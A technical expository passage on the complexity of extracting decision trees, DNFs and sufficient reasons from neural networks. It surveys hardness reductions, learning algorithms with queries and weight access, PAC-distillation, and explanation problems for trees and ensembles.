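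Boosting, a standard technique in learning theory, turns a learner that is slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. But it does this by taking a vote among many hypotheses, and a vote among rule lists is not itself a rule list. The accuracy of a proper learner therefore has to be studied separately.

### Amplifying a small difference in size

For DNFs of polynomial size, Alekhnovich and colleagues allow a much longer answer. They use Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian's theorem that it is hard (under randomized reductions) to distinguish graphs that need few colours from graphs that need nearly as many colours as they have vertices. The proof builds examples from lists of r vertices instead of single vertices, which raises the number of rules roughly to the r-th power. If the two cases for a graph with n vertices are n^0.1 and n^0.9 colours, and r = 10, then either a list of n rules fits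 or every good list needs about n⁹, ignoring logarithms. Since Feige and Kilian's exponents can be arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, the gap can exceed any fixed polynomial.

The weakness of this result is that it concerns a tiny error, 1/n⁶, which is one in a trillion for 100 vertices. The theorem rules out a learner that can reach any requested accuracy in time polynomial in 1/ε, but not one that stops at 1% error. Khot and Saket's theorem applies at 1% error, but only to learners that return a constant number of rules. Neither theorem rules out a learner that sees data from a two-term DNF and returns n rules with 1% error.

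The proof for decision trees starts from the hitting-set problem, which is to find k elements that include at least one member of each of m given sets. Each set becomes an accepted example with 1s at the positions of its members, and the all-zeros string is a rejected example. A tree that labels all the examples correctly must test at least one member of every set on the path the all-zeros string takes, because the example for a set with no tested member would follow the same path and get the same label.

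At this point, a hitting set with three times as many elements only makes the path three times as long. Alekhnovich and colleagues therefore replace each variable by the parity of several new bits, and a tree cannot determine a parity without testing all its bits. This turns a constant factor in the hitting-set problem into a constant power in the size of the tree. With five bits per parity, a tree that reads two parities in full has 1,024 leaves, while one that reads six has 1,024 cubed, or about a billion.

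This theorem assumes that no randomized algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(n^λ) for any λ < 1. The algorithm that refuted ETH in October 2026 does not contradict this assumption, because its running time, according to Computational Complexity, is 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), and for large n that exponent is greater than n^λ for every λ < 1. The later NP-hardness proof in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) also applies to learners that may choose some of their own inputs.

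### Short rules are easier

The rules in the colouring reduction are few but long. With 100 vertices and three colours, each variable is missing from exactly one of the three terms, so the terms contain 200 literals in total, an average of about 67 conditions each. A person would probably prefer more rules with fewer conditions, and fast algorithms can find those.

Suppose each rule is a term with at most k conditions, or literals. A learner can list all such terms, remove every term that accepts a negative example, and return the OR of the rest. The resulting DNF fits the data if any DNF with terms this short does. The running time is n^O(k), which is polynomial for a fixed k such as three.

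The resulting list may have thousands of terms, but applying the greedy method for truth tables to the accepted examples can shorten it. If ten rules are enough for 10,000 accepted examples, the greedy list has fewer than 100. That is still much longer than ten, but it is a guarantee for a form that people can read. The number of inputs limits the method in practice, since 10,000 input bits allow about 1.3 trillion terms of three literals.

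Long rules matter less when the inputs are uniformly random, because they rarely apply. A rule with ten conditions accepts fewer than one input in a thousand. Leaving all such rules out of a list of ten adds less than 1% error, so the learner only has to find the shorter ones. Verbeurgt's 1990 algorithm, which Ghoshal and Saket cite, learns polynomial-size DNFs under the uniform distribution in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of log n. The hardness proofs instead rely on carefully chosen inputs, such as strings with just one or two 0s.

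### Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm for trees

In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published an algorithm that learns decision trees under any distribution of inputs and always returns a tree. It learns trees with s leaves over n variables in time n^O(log s), using a measure of complexity called rank. A leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below a test have different ranks, the tree's rank is the larger of the two, and if they have the same rank, the tree's rank is one higher. A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, so a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

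The search for a tree of rank at most r that fits a set of examples goes as follows:

1. If all the examples have the same label, return a leaf with that label. If they do not and r = 0, report failure.
2. Otherwise, pick a variable that takes both values in the examples, split them by its value, and search for a tree of rank at most r − 1 on each side.
3. If both searches succeed, join the two trees. If only one succeeds, search the other side again with rank r. Join the trees if this works, and report failure if it does not.
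4. If neither search succeeds, go on to the next variable. When no variables are left, report failure.

Step 3 saves the most time, because the algorithm never has to go back and try a different variable. Any tree that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them, so if one side has no tree of rank r, the whole set has none either. Step 4 cannot miss a solution, because in any tree of rank r, at least one of the two subtrees below the first test has rank at most r − 1.

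When the examples are all eight inputs to the majority of three bits x, y and z, the search fails with r = 1, since fixing any one bit leaves an AND or an OR of the other two, and neither is constant. With r = 2, it tries x first. When x = 0, the majority is y∧z, which a tree of rank 1 computes by answering 0 if y = 0 and testing z otherwise. When x = 1, the majority is y∨z, which also has a tree of rank 1. Joining the two trees under a test of x gives the six-leaf tree described earlier for majority. If the examples also contain irrelevant bits, the search may try one of those first. With enough examples, both sides of that test still show the full majority function, which no tree of rank 1 fits, so the search moves on to another bit.

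Servedio gives a running time of O(m·(n + 1)^(2r)) for m examples. For 100 input bits and a tree with eight leaves, r is at most 3, so the bound is about 10¹² steps per example. Each doubling of the number of leaves multiplies the bound by about 10,000. These are worst-case figures, but they show how quickly the method becomes impractical, even for trees that would fit on a page.

The algorithm can return a tree far larger than the one it is meant to recover, because it controls the tree's rank but not its number of leaves. A tree of rank 3 over 100 variables can have up to 166,751 leaves, even when a tree with eight leaves would do. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) note in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that the returned tree can have n^Ω(log s) leaves, where n is the number of variables and s is the size of the target tree. A tree that large has the required form but isn't much use to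 a reader.

At rank 1 the tree is much more readable because it is a decision list, a chain of the form "if x₃ is 0, answer yes; otherwise, if x₇ is 1, answer no; otherwise…". Ronald Rivest showed that a greedy method learns these lists in polynomial time. It finds a condition for which all remaining examples that satisfy it have the same label, makes that the next rule, removes those examples and repeats. The method also works for conditions that combine up to k literals, in time n^O(k).

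Practitioners mostly build trees greedily, with programs such as CART and C4.5, which choose the test that looks best at each step and never revise it. This can produce trees far larger than necessary. Suppose the label is the parity of two bits among n uniformly random ones. A tree with four leaves is exact, but no single bit is correlated with the label. A program that chooses tests by correlation may therefore test irrelevant bits first, and Blanc and colleagues point out that it can build a tree with a number of leaves proportional to 2ⁿ before it does better than guessing. They also prove that such greedy programs sometimes build trees of more than polynomial size for monotone functions, where correlation is a much better guide.

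Nobody knows whether the n^O(log s) running time of Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm is the best possible. Koch, Strassle and Tan proved in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) that learning trees properly to an error of 1/n takes more than polynomial time, even if the answer may be a DNF. Their proof assumes a randomized form of ETH, which OpenAI's algorithm and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted, so it no longer supports the bound. A stronger bound of n^Ω(log s), which would match the algorithm's running time, depends on a conjecture about the hardness of set cover. Bshouty extended both bounds to monotone trees and DNFs under the same assumptions in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (2023).

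### Where the gap between proper and improper learning narrows

A similar recursive search works for DNFs with long rules, though much more slowly. Alekhnovich and colleagues split the examples on one literal after another, and stop as soon as a DNF with terms of at most b literals fits what remains. While longer terms remain in the target, some literal occurs in at least a fraction b/(2n) of them, and the terms containing it disappear on the side where it is false. A larger b means fewer splits but more short terms to try, and the best balance for a target with s terms is b = √(n·log s). Adding the conditions along each path to the terms at its end gives a single DNF. The total time is n^O(√(n·log s)).

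If the learner doesn't have to output rules in the required form, the fastest known method is faster but still far from polynomial time. In *Learning DNF in Time 2^Õ(n^(1/3))*, Klivans and Servedio show that thresholding a polynomial of degree O(n^(1/3)·log s) can compute any DNF with s terms, and linear programming can again find the coefficients. For 1,000 inputs and a target of polynomial size, the exponent in the running time is about 10 for prediction and 32 for rules, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

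Proper and improper learning differ most for targets with a few long rules, where prediction takes polynomial time but finding the rules is NP-hard. For targets with many long rules, prediction itself is probably intractable. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn general DNFs in any form if it is hard to certify that random K-SAT formulas have no solution.

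## Extracting rules with queries and access to the weights

The hardness proofs for learning from random examples assume that the learner cannot choose its inputs. Someone explaining a network can run it on any input and read its weights, and this access makes some of the hard cases easy.

Suppose a network computes the three-term DNF for the five-vertex ring on every input, not just on the ten listed examples. It accepts the input with 0s at vertices 1 and 3, because both are red, and rejects the input with 0s at vertices 1 and 4, because their colours differ. Querying every pair of vertices therefore reveals the colouring and the three rules. The hardness proof does not apply to learners that can make such queries, because whoever runs the reduction could not answer them without already knowing the colouring. Dana Angluin showed in the 1980s that, for any fixed k, queries make k-term DNFs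 properly learnable in polynomial time.

Queries also help find the relevant inputs of a junta, a function that depends on only k of its n bits. Given two inputs with different outputs, an algorithm can repeatedly halve the set of bits on which they differ, finding one relevant bit among 1,000 with about ten evaluations. The fastest known algorithm that uses only uniformly random examples takes about n^(0.6k) time, according to Servedio, or about a billion steps when five of 1,000 bits are relevant.

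Valiant's 1984 paper gave a proper learner for monotone DNFs that uses queries. It takes an accepted input and switches off its 1s one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the input accepted. The remaining 1s form a term of the shortest DNF, and any random example that the current rules get wrong provides the next starting point. General DNFs are harder to learn. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns k-term DNFs over n variables in time poly(n) · 2^Õ(√k), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, but it outputs a thresholded polynomial rather than a list of rules.

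### Targets that stay hard with queries

To prove hardness for learners with queries, a reduction needs a target function it can evaluate without knowing the solution to the hard problem. Feldman (2005), in *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries*, found such a target for DNFs. Its simplest form rejects an input exactly when at least two bits are 0 and every two of those 0s belong to adjacent vertices. The reduction can evaluate this from the graph alone. The target gives the vertex and edge examples the same labels as before.

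The target also has a DNF that is short if the graph needs few colours. It has one term per colour, as before, and an extra term for each pair of non-adjacent vertices, which accepts whenever both of their bits are 0. The extra terms reveal nothing about the colouring. They also make the target accept every input with 0s at two non-adjacent vertices, so queries on those inputs no longer reveal the colouring. But there can be up to n²/2 extra terms, so the length of the DNF would depend little on the number of colours. Feldman therefore uses lists of r vertices, as Alekhnovich and colleagues did for random examples. The number of colour terms then grows like the r-th power of the number of colours, and the extra terms have little effect on the length.

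No polynomial-time algorithm with queries learns DNFs properly, however many rules it may return, unless NP = RP. This holds even if the algorithm may return an OR of step neurons instead of a DNF. As with random examples, the proof only rules out reaching a tiny error, about 1/n⁶ for a graph with n vertices.

Koch, Strassle and Tan proved hardness for decision trees only in 2023, in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, by a reduction from Vertex Cover. Their basic function has one input bit per vertex and accepts exactly when the bits that are 1 mark the two ends of an edge. In any decision tree for this function, the path followed by the all-zeros input must test at least one end of every edge. Otherwise, the input marking a missed edge would follow the same path and be wrongly rejected. The vertices tested on the path therefore form a vertex cover, so if the graph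 has no small cover, the path must be long.

This difference is too small to detect from the size of the whole tree. For a graph with n vertices, m edges and a smallest cover of k vertices, the tree needs at least k + m tests, but the best general construction uses up to k + m + mn. The proof therefore gives each vertex ℓ extra bits as copies. The function accepts if the original bits mark an edge and all the copies for its two ends are also 1. The smallest tree now has between (ℓ + 1)(k + m) and (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn tests, and the mn term becomes negligible for large ℓ.

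A graph with four vertices and three edges gives 80 input bits when the construction uses 19 copies. If the edges form a star, one vertex covers them all, and some tree has at most 92 tests. If they form a path, a cover needs two vertices, and every tree has at least 100 tests. A learner that always found the smallest tree could therefore distinguish graphs with small covers from graphs that need larger ones, which is NP-hard for large graphs even when the cover sizes differ by a constant factor.

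A PAC learner may make mistakes, so the proof also has to show that trees with a few errors are large. For the basic function, a tree needs k + m tests even if it only has to be right on the inputs that mark an edge, the same inputs with one of the two 1s changed to 0, and the all-zeros input. To allow a constant error rate, Koch, Strassle and Tan use the fact that it is also hard to find a small set of vertices that covers *nearly* all the edges.

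*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extended the result to learners that may return somewhat larger trees. The new target function is the exclusive-or of r copies of the old one, each with its own inputs. The size of its smallest tree is about the r-th power of the size of the original's smallest tree, so a small relative difference in size grows with r. For example, a 1% difference becomes a factor of about two with 70 copies.

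The exact assumptions and limits are as follows:

| Target, with s terms or leaves | Answers that remain too hard to find | Error that remains too hard to reach | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF | DNF of any polynomial size | 1/n⁶ | NP ≠ RP |
| Decision tree | tree with s leaves | a fixed constant | NP ≠ RP |
| Decision tree | tree with C·s leaves, for any constant C | a constant that depends on C | NP ≠ RP |
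| Decision tree | tree with 2^((log s)^γ)·s leaves, for any γ < 1 | shrinks as s grows | SAT has no randomized quasi-polynomial algorithm |

The 2023 paper's title includes "NP-hard", but its reduction is randomized, so a fast learner would imply NP = RP rather than P = NP. The paper also derives an exponential lower bound from the assumption that SAT takes exponential time. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 refute this assumption, so the exponential bound no longer has support. The NP-hardness result is unaffected because it never relied on the assumption.

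None of these theorems rules out a fast query algorithm that returns a tree with s² leaves. For a target with 20 leaves, that tree would have 400, which may still be few enough to study. Koch, Strassle and Tan conjecture that no query algorithm can return an accurate tree of any size in time n^o(log s), which would make Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm essentially optimal. Nobody has proved the conjecture, even under the usual assumptions.

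### From queries to weights

Access to the weights is at least as powerful as queries, since anyone who has the weights can run the network. The hardness proofs nevertheless carry over:

1. The reduction starts from a graph and runs the learner, so it has to answer the learner's queries itself, in polynomial time.
2. To do so, it must have an efficient procedure for evaluating the target. Such a procedure can be turned into a circuit of polynomial size, and the gate construction turns the circuit into a ReLU network.
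3. Suppose an algorithm could read the weights of any network and find a small tree whenever one exists. Running it on this network would solve the graph problem, just as the query learner would have done.

The second step needs a fixed circuit to give the learner. Both proofs provide one, because the graph determines each target completely before the learner starts. A reduction that invented random answers as the queries arrived would not. For trees, *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* directly states the stronger result that the problem stays hard even if the learner receives full descriptions of the target and the distribution, and even if the target is described by a decision tree. In the star example, testing all four vertices in turn gives a correct tree with at most 152 tests. This tree can be written down without solving a vertex cover problem, but getting from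 such a tree to the smallest one is hard.

The network for the tree problem is remarkably simple. It needs one hidden unit per edge:

h = relu(S − T − (2ℓ + 1)).

Here S is the sum of all the bits for the edge's two ends, including copies, and T is the sum of the original bits for all other vertices. The unit outputs 1 if the original bits mark this edge and all the copies of its ends are on, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of its hidden units. The network for the star has three hidden units, and their weights show which vertices each edge joins.

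Someone who reads this network's weights can recover the graph and describe the behaviour in one sentence: the network accepts when the marked vertices are the ends of an edge and all their copies are on. However, finding the smallest decision tree for this behaviour is NP-hard. The theorem therefore shows that a reader can understand a network completely and still be unable to find its shortest explanation in a prescribed language.

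The argument does not apply to every limit on queries. Suppose a network accepts a single secret string of 40 bits. Finding the string by trial takes up to 2⁴⁰ queries, about a trillion, but if one neuron does the checking, a learner with access to the weights can read the string from their signs. The difficulty is that the learner lacks information, which the weights provide. By contrast, in the vertex-cover problem, the learner has all the information from the start and lacks only a fast way to use it. Cryptographic obfuscation also limits what reading code can reveal in the worst case. Under suitable assumptions, it can rewrite some programs so that their text reveals essentially nothing beyond what running them would.

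### Trees under uniform inputs

The hard distributions for trees concentrate on a few special inputs. On uniformly random inputs, the star network with 80 bits accepts fewer than one input in a trillion, so the one-leaf tree "always no" is almost always correct. The general problem is also much easier on uniform inputs.

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour showed in the early 1990s how to predict the output of any small tree in polynomial time with queries. They write bits and outputs as +1 and −1, so the parity of a set of bits is their product. Every Boolean function is then a unique weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. For instance, the majority of three bits is (x + y + z − xyz)/2. The weight of a parity measures how closely that parity agrees with the function on uniformly random inputs, and the squares of the weights add up to 1.

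In the expansion of a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s, because a leaf d tests deep contributes 2^d parities, each with weight ±1/2^d, and so adds at most 1 to the total. A few large weights are therefore enough to approximate the function, and dropping all weights below ε/s in absolute value changes the prediction on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

With n bits there are 2ⁿ parities, too many to check one by one. The algorithm therefore groups them by which of the first r bits they contain and estimates the sum of squared weights in each group. It does this by querying pairs of inputs that agree on all bits after the first r, which random examples would almost never include. It discards groups with a small sum and splits the others by the next bit. Since all the squares add up to 1, at most 1/β groups have a sum of β or more, so the list stays short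 at every stage. Servedio gives the running time as polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

The result is a weighted vote among parities rather than a tree. For a tree with 16 leaves and 10% error, the bound allows up to 2,560 parities, too many to explain a tree that fits on half a page. Jeffrey Jackson later extended the method to DNFs by combining it with boosting, though the output is again not a DNF. Feldman shows that if the output must be a DNF, then even with queries and uniform inputs it is hard to get within a factor of a small power of log n of the shortest one, unless NP = RP. The proof uses functions that depend on only log n of the n bits, and an error so small that the DNF has to be exact.

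To build a decision tree, one can measure each variable's influence, the probability that replacing its value with a fresh coin toss changes the output. For the parity of two bits among many, only those two have any influence, so a greedy algorithm that always tests the most influential variable finds the smallest tree immediately, unlike programs that choose variables by their correlation with the output. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2019 that, at any constant error, this method needs at most s^O(log s) leaves for a target with s leaves, and that for some targets it needs nearly that many.

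Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, improve on the greedy method by trying many influential variables at each node instead of only the top one. Two facts keep the search small:

- Any tree with s leaves can be pruned so that every variable it tests has influence at least τ at that point, at the cost of an additional error of at most τ·log₂ s. Wherever a test has too little influence, the pruning replaces it with whichever of its two subtrees fits better.
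- The influences of all the variables add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ variables can reach the threshold.

With s = 16 and an error of 10%, τ is 0.025, and at most 160 variables need to be tried at each node, even if the network has a million inputs. The full running time is about n²·(s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)), which is n^O(log log n) for trees of polynomial size and constant error. With a million inputs, log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3, while log₂ n, the exponent in the older algorithms, is about 20. The advance is still more theoretical than practical, because seven levels with 160 variables and two outcomes each allow about 10¹⁷ paths in the worst case.

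This algorithm suits the task of explaining networks because it returns a tree with at most s leaves, whereas Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm can produce large trees, and because it works even if the network only roughly resembles a small tree. In that case, the returned tree's error exceeds that of the best tree with s leaves by at most ε. No fully polynomial algorithm was known when *Open Problem* (2022) posed the question, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the 2021 running time.

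### PAC-distillation

None of these algorithms uses the network's weights. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines PAC-distillation, a learning problem in which the algorithm can. To distill from a source class F to a target class G, the algorithm receives a model f from F, including its weights if it is a network, and random inputs from an unknown distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a model g from G that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. PAC learning is the same task without access to f, so distillation is never harder.

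Distillation often needs much less data than PAC learning. If the classes are countable and every model in F has arbitrarily good approximations in G, then O(log(1/δ)/ε) inputs are enough, however rich G is. The corresponding formula for PAC learning also includes the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. But this result bounds only the amount of data, and finding g may still take exponential time. Distilling arbitrary networks into the smallest trees is NP-hard, by the argument from queries to weights.

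Boix-Adserà therefore adds an assumption about how the network computes its answers. Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden neurons' outputs on input x. Each node of a decision tree corresponds to an AND of the literals on the path to it. The linear-representation condition requires that, for every such AND, some weighted sum of the entries of φ(x) equals the AND's value on every input x. The weights must also be small, with a Euclidean norm of at most τ.

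The two-unit majority network from the beginning does not satisfy this condition. Both hidden units give 0 on the inputs 100 and 010, so no weighted sum of them can equal x, which is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. The network computes exactly the same function as a six-leaf tree but contains none of the tree's intermediate steps. A network could satisfy the condition if it had a separate neuron for each node of the tree, or if it spread the same information over many neurons.

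Given a network that satisfies the condition, the algorithm first searches for useful ANDs and then assembles them into a tree:

1. Start with the empty AND, which is always true and corresponds to the root.
2. For each candidate AND, run a linear probe: fit a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with small weights, to the AND's value on uniformly random inputs.
3. Discard the candidates that the probe cannot fit well. Extend each remaining one by every possible literal, and probe the longer ANDs in the same way.
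4. Stop at the chosen depth. For every AND found, use inputs from D to estimate how often the network answers yes and no when the AND is true.
5. Use dynamic programming, which builds the best subtrees from the bottom up, to find the tree of the permitted size that agrees with the network most often.

The search cannot miss a node of the right tree, because each node's AND extends its parent's by one literal, and the condition guarantees that the parent passes the probe. The list of candidates also stays manageable, because small weighted sums of a network's bounded outputs can match only a limited number of different ANDs. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4)·τ²·B² different ANDs of k literals can pass, where B is the maximum length of the vector φ(x).

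Under uniform inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, s, 1/ε, τ and B. For other distributions, it is also polynomial in 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree, so the method is fast only for shallow trees. Uniform inputs remove the dependence on 2^r because they rarely reach deep nodes, so the algorithm can ignore those nodes.

The linear-representation condition lets the algorithm test, at each step, which ANDs the network already encodes, instead of searching blindly through all possible ANDs. Under uniform inputs, this condition alone improves the running time from almost polynomial to polynomial. For arbitrary distributions, the restriction to shallow trees also matters. The NP-hard instances meet neither condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their all-zeros path tests an entire vertex cover, so 2^r is exponential. The hidden units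 in the edge network are all 0 unless the input marks a complete edge, so they don't encode the tree's early tests.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to imitate random decision trees over 100 input bits. There were five trees for each depth from 2 to 5, and each network was a five-layer ResNet, a common design with shortcut connections between layers. Instead of a fixed threshold, the experiments kept a set number of the best-fitting ANDs at each step. The results show how much searching this took:

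| Depth of tree | ANDs kept per step | Agreement with the five trees | Probes run | Share of all possible ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The depth-5 trees have at most 32 leaves, so the method recovered explanations small enough to read, and it found them among about 2.5 billion possible ANDs. This is good evidence that training can produce networks close enough to the condition for the search to work. But each network was trained on examples labelled by a small tree, so a small tree was certain to describe the data. A network trained on photographs or text may not resemble any small tree. The probes also use uniformly random bit strings. For an image classifier these would be images of noise,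 so the condition would have to hold on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

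## Rules for a single decision and circuits inside the network

Even when no small decision tree approximates a network, the network may make individual decisions for simple reasons. A loan applicant rejected by a model needs an explanation of only that decision, and a researcher studying a network's internals may want to find only the neurons behind one behaviour. These tasks are narrower than translating the whole network into rules, but in the worst case the best answer can be just as hard to find.

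### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input bits whose current values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other bits take. For example, if a network that computes the majority of three bits receives x = y = 1 and z = 0, the bits x and y are a sufficient reason for its output of 1. Each sufficient reason gives an if-then rule that covers the input and has no exceptions. The full set of input bits is always a sufficient reason, so the important question is how short a reason can be.

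Take a loan model that consists of a single step neuron:

accept if 4·job − 3·default + 2·house + over40 ≥ 3.

An applicant has a job, has never defaulted, owns a house and is over forty, which gives a score of 7. If we fix none of these facts, the lowest possible score is −3, for someone who has defaulted, has no job or house, and is not over forty. Fixing "has a job" raises the lowest score by 4, "no default" by 3, "owns a house" by 2 and "over forty" by 1. The lowest score must rise by 6 to reach the threshold. No single fact raises it that much, but the first two together do, so "has a job and has never defaulted" is a minimum sufficient reason, meaning that no shorter one exists.

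Barceló and colleagues prove that this greedy method always finds a minimum reason for a step neuron. The method works because the worst value of each free bit depends only on the sign of that bit's weight. In a network with hidden layers, the worst value of one bit can depend on all the others, and even checking a proposed reason may require searching through the settings of the free bits.

### Four questions and three kinds of model

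Barceló and colleagues compare networks with step neurons and with decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flow chart like a decision tree, except that its branches may merge again. (In the diagrams they consider, no path tests the same bit twice.) The results are:

| Question about an input | Decision diagram | Step neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most k bits change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
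| Is this set of bits a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k bits? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some bits are fixed, how many settings of the rest does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

#P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems, and its standard complete problem is to count the inputs that a formula accepts. Researchers believe that #P-complete problems are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

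Every question is at least as hard for networks as for the other models, which agrees with the common view that networks are harder to interpret. Whether diagrams or step neurons are easier depends on the question. The count in the last row is hard for a step neuron only if its weights have many digits. With small integer weights, a table of the reachable sums gives the count quickly. For any model, random sampling quickly estimates the accepted share, as it does for approximate faithfulness.

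The third row concerns the explanation people would most like, a small set of input bits that fixes the decision. Deciding whether such a set exists is in Σ₂ᵖ because there must be a choice of bits that keeps the decision the same for all values of the others. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by reduction from a Σ₂ᵖ-complete version of the term-shortening problem that Dick and Umans used for DNF size. In that version, the task is to decide whether some k literals of a given term are enough to make the DNF true.

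The obvious reduction can give the wrong answer. It converts the DNF into a network and looks for a short reason why the network accepts an input that satisfies the term, but that reason may use variables outside the term. For example, if the DNF is p ∨ (a∧b), the term is a∧b and k = 1, the correct answer is no, because neither a nor b alone forces the DNF to be true. But on the input a = b = p = 1, the single fact p = 1 is a sufficient reason, so the reduction wrongly answers yes.

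The solution is to make k + 1 copies of every outside variable and require the formula to hold for each set of copies. The example becomes (p₁ ∨ (a∧b)) ∧ (p₂ ∨ (a∧b)), and p₁ = 1 is no longer enough, since p₂ may be 0. A reason with at most k bits fixes no variable in at least one set of copies. It must make the formula true for that set using only the term's own variables, so it also solves the original problem. Finding the shortest reason for one decision is therefore complete for the same class as finding the shortest formula for the whole function.

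### Settling for a longer reason

Even a reason that is merely close to the shortest can be hard to find, because finding one can reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. Given a formula F with 100 variables, we can build a network whose input is 10,000 separate copies of these variables and one extra bit t. The network accepts only when t = 1 and F is false on every copy. The input to explain has t = 1 and all other bits 0. We can assume F is false on all zeros, since otherwise we already know it is satisfiable. If F is never true, t = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. If F is true on some input, any copy left entirely free could take that input and make the network reject, so the reason must fix t and at least one bit in every copy, which is at least 10,001 bits.

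A fast algorithm that always came within a factor of 10,000 of the shortest reason could therefore decide whether F is satisfiable. Adding more copies brings the factor closer to the total number of inputs. In 2021, Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved a limit of this strength for reasons that only have to preserve the decision with a chosen probability δ when the other bits are random. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive constant. Sampling makes it easy to check such a reason approximately, but choosing the bits is still hard.

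A minimal reason, one from which no bit can be dropped, is much easier to find than a minimum one. A simple algorithm starts with all the input bits and tries removing each in turn, restoring it if the remaining bits are not a sufficient reason. One pass of n checks is enough for n bits, because a bit that was necessary when more bits were fixed is still necessary when fewer are. Each check is a coNP problem when the model is a network, but a SAT solver or a similar tool can often handle it. No polynomial number of such checks is enough to find a minimum reason in general, unless Σ₂ᵖ is easier than researchers believe.

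The result depends on the order of removal. In the loan example, "has a job" can be removed first, because the other three facts raise the lowest score by exactly 6. None of those three can then be removed, so the method returns "no default, owns a house and over forty", although two facts would be enough. The returned reason can be much longer than the shortest one. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 99 and 99 weights of 1, its threshold is 99 and all inputs are 1. The shortest reason is the single bit with weight 99, but removing that bit first leaves a reason of 99 bits.

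### Trees can be hard to question too

Barceló and colleagues show that the table's one hard problem for decision diagrams is already NP-complete for decision trees. To encode a directed graph without cycles, they number the vertices so that every edge leads from a lower number to a higher one, give each vertex a bit, and set all the bits to 1. The tree tests the bits from the highest number down and accepts if they are all 1. If it reaches a 0, it tests the bits of the vertices with edges into that vertex and accepts if at least one of them is 1. A set of bits fixed at 1 is then a sufficient reason exactly when every vertex outside the set has an edge from a vertex inside it. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard.

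A tree does provide one reason without further computation, because the tests on the input's path force the answer. A tree with ten levels therefore never needs more than ten conditions to justify a decision. The hard cases have long paths, like the all-ones path in this proof, which tests every bit.

Other simple questions about decision trees are also hard. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) defines a logical language for questions about models. One such question is whether a partly specified input can be completed so that the model accepts it and would still accept it if any single feature were flipped. Answering this question is NP-hard for decision trees.

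A tree built from a 3-SAT formula shows why. Each clause has a switch, and the tree tests the switches in turn. If all of them are on, it accepts. At the first switch that is off, it tests the three variables of that clause and accepts if the clause is true. Suppose all switches are specified as on and the variables are left open. Flipping a variable then has no effect, and flipping a switch preserves the acceptance only if its clause is true. Some choice of variable values therefore makes the acceptance stable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For 100 clauses, the tree has only 400 tests, and anyone can follow it for a given input.

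Many useful questions can still be answered in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues give a method for questions that only ask whether inputs with certain properties exist, such as whether the model accepts any married applicant without children. They ran 60 random queries on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features, and none took longer than 2.5 seconds.

Restricting an explanation to realistic inputs can make a decision tree harder to explain. A sufficient reason must normally hold for every setting of the free bits, including images that look like noise. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers reasons that must hold only on inputs a second model classifies as realistic. If the second model is a neural network, even a minimal reason for a decision tree becomes NP-hard to find. For example, if the tree outputs the bit x, which is currently 1, we can leave x out of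 the reason only if the second model classifies every input with x = 0 as unrealistic. Proving that a network rejects all such inputs is coNP-hard. Narrowing the range of inputs may shorten the reason, but finding it then requires analysing the network that defines the range.

### Votes among simple models

Many practical models combine the votes of simpler ones, as a random forest does with decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that such a model can be hard to explain even when every model it combines is tiny.

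A 3-SAT formula with m clauses can also be encoded as a majority vote of decision trees. Each clause becomes a tree with at most four leaves, and another m − 1 trees always output no. A majority then requires every clause tree to output yes, so some input wins the vote exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Bassan and colleagues prove that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for ensembles of constant-size trees or step neurons, and that finding a minimum one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as for networks.

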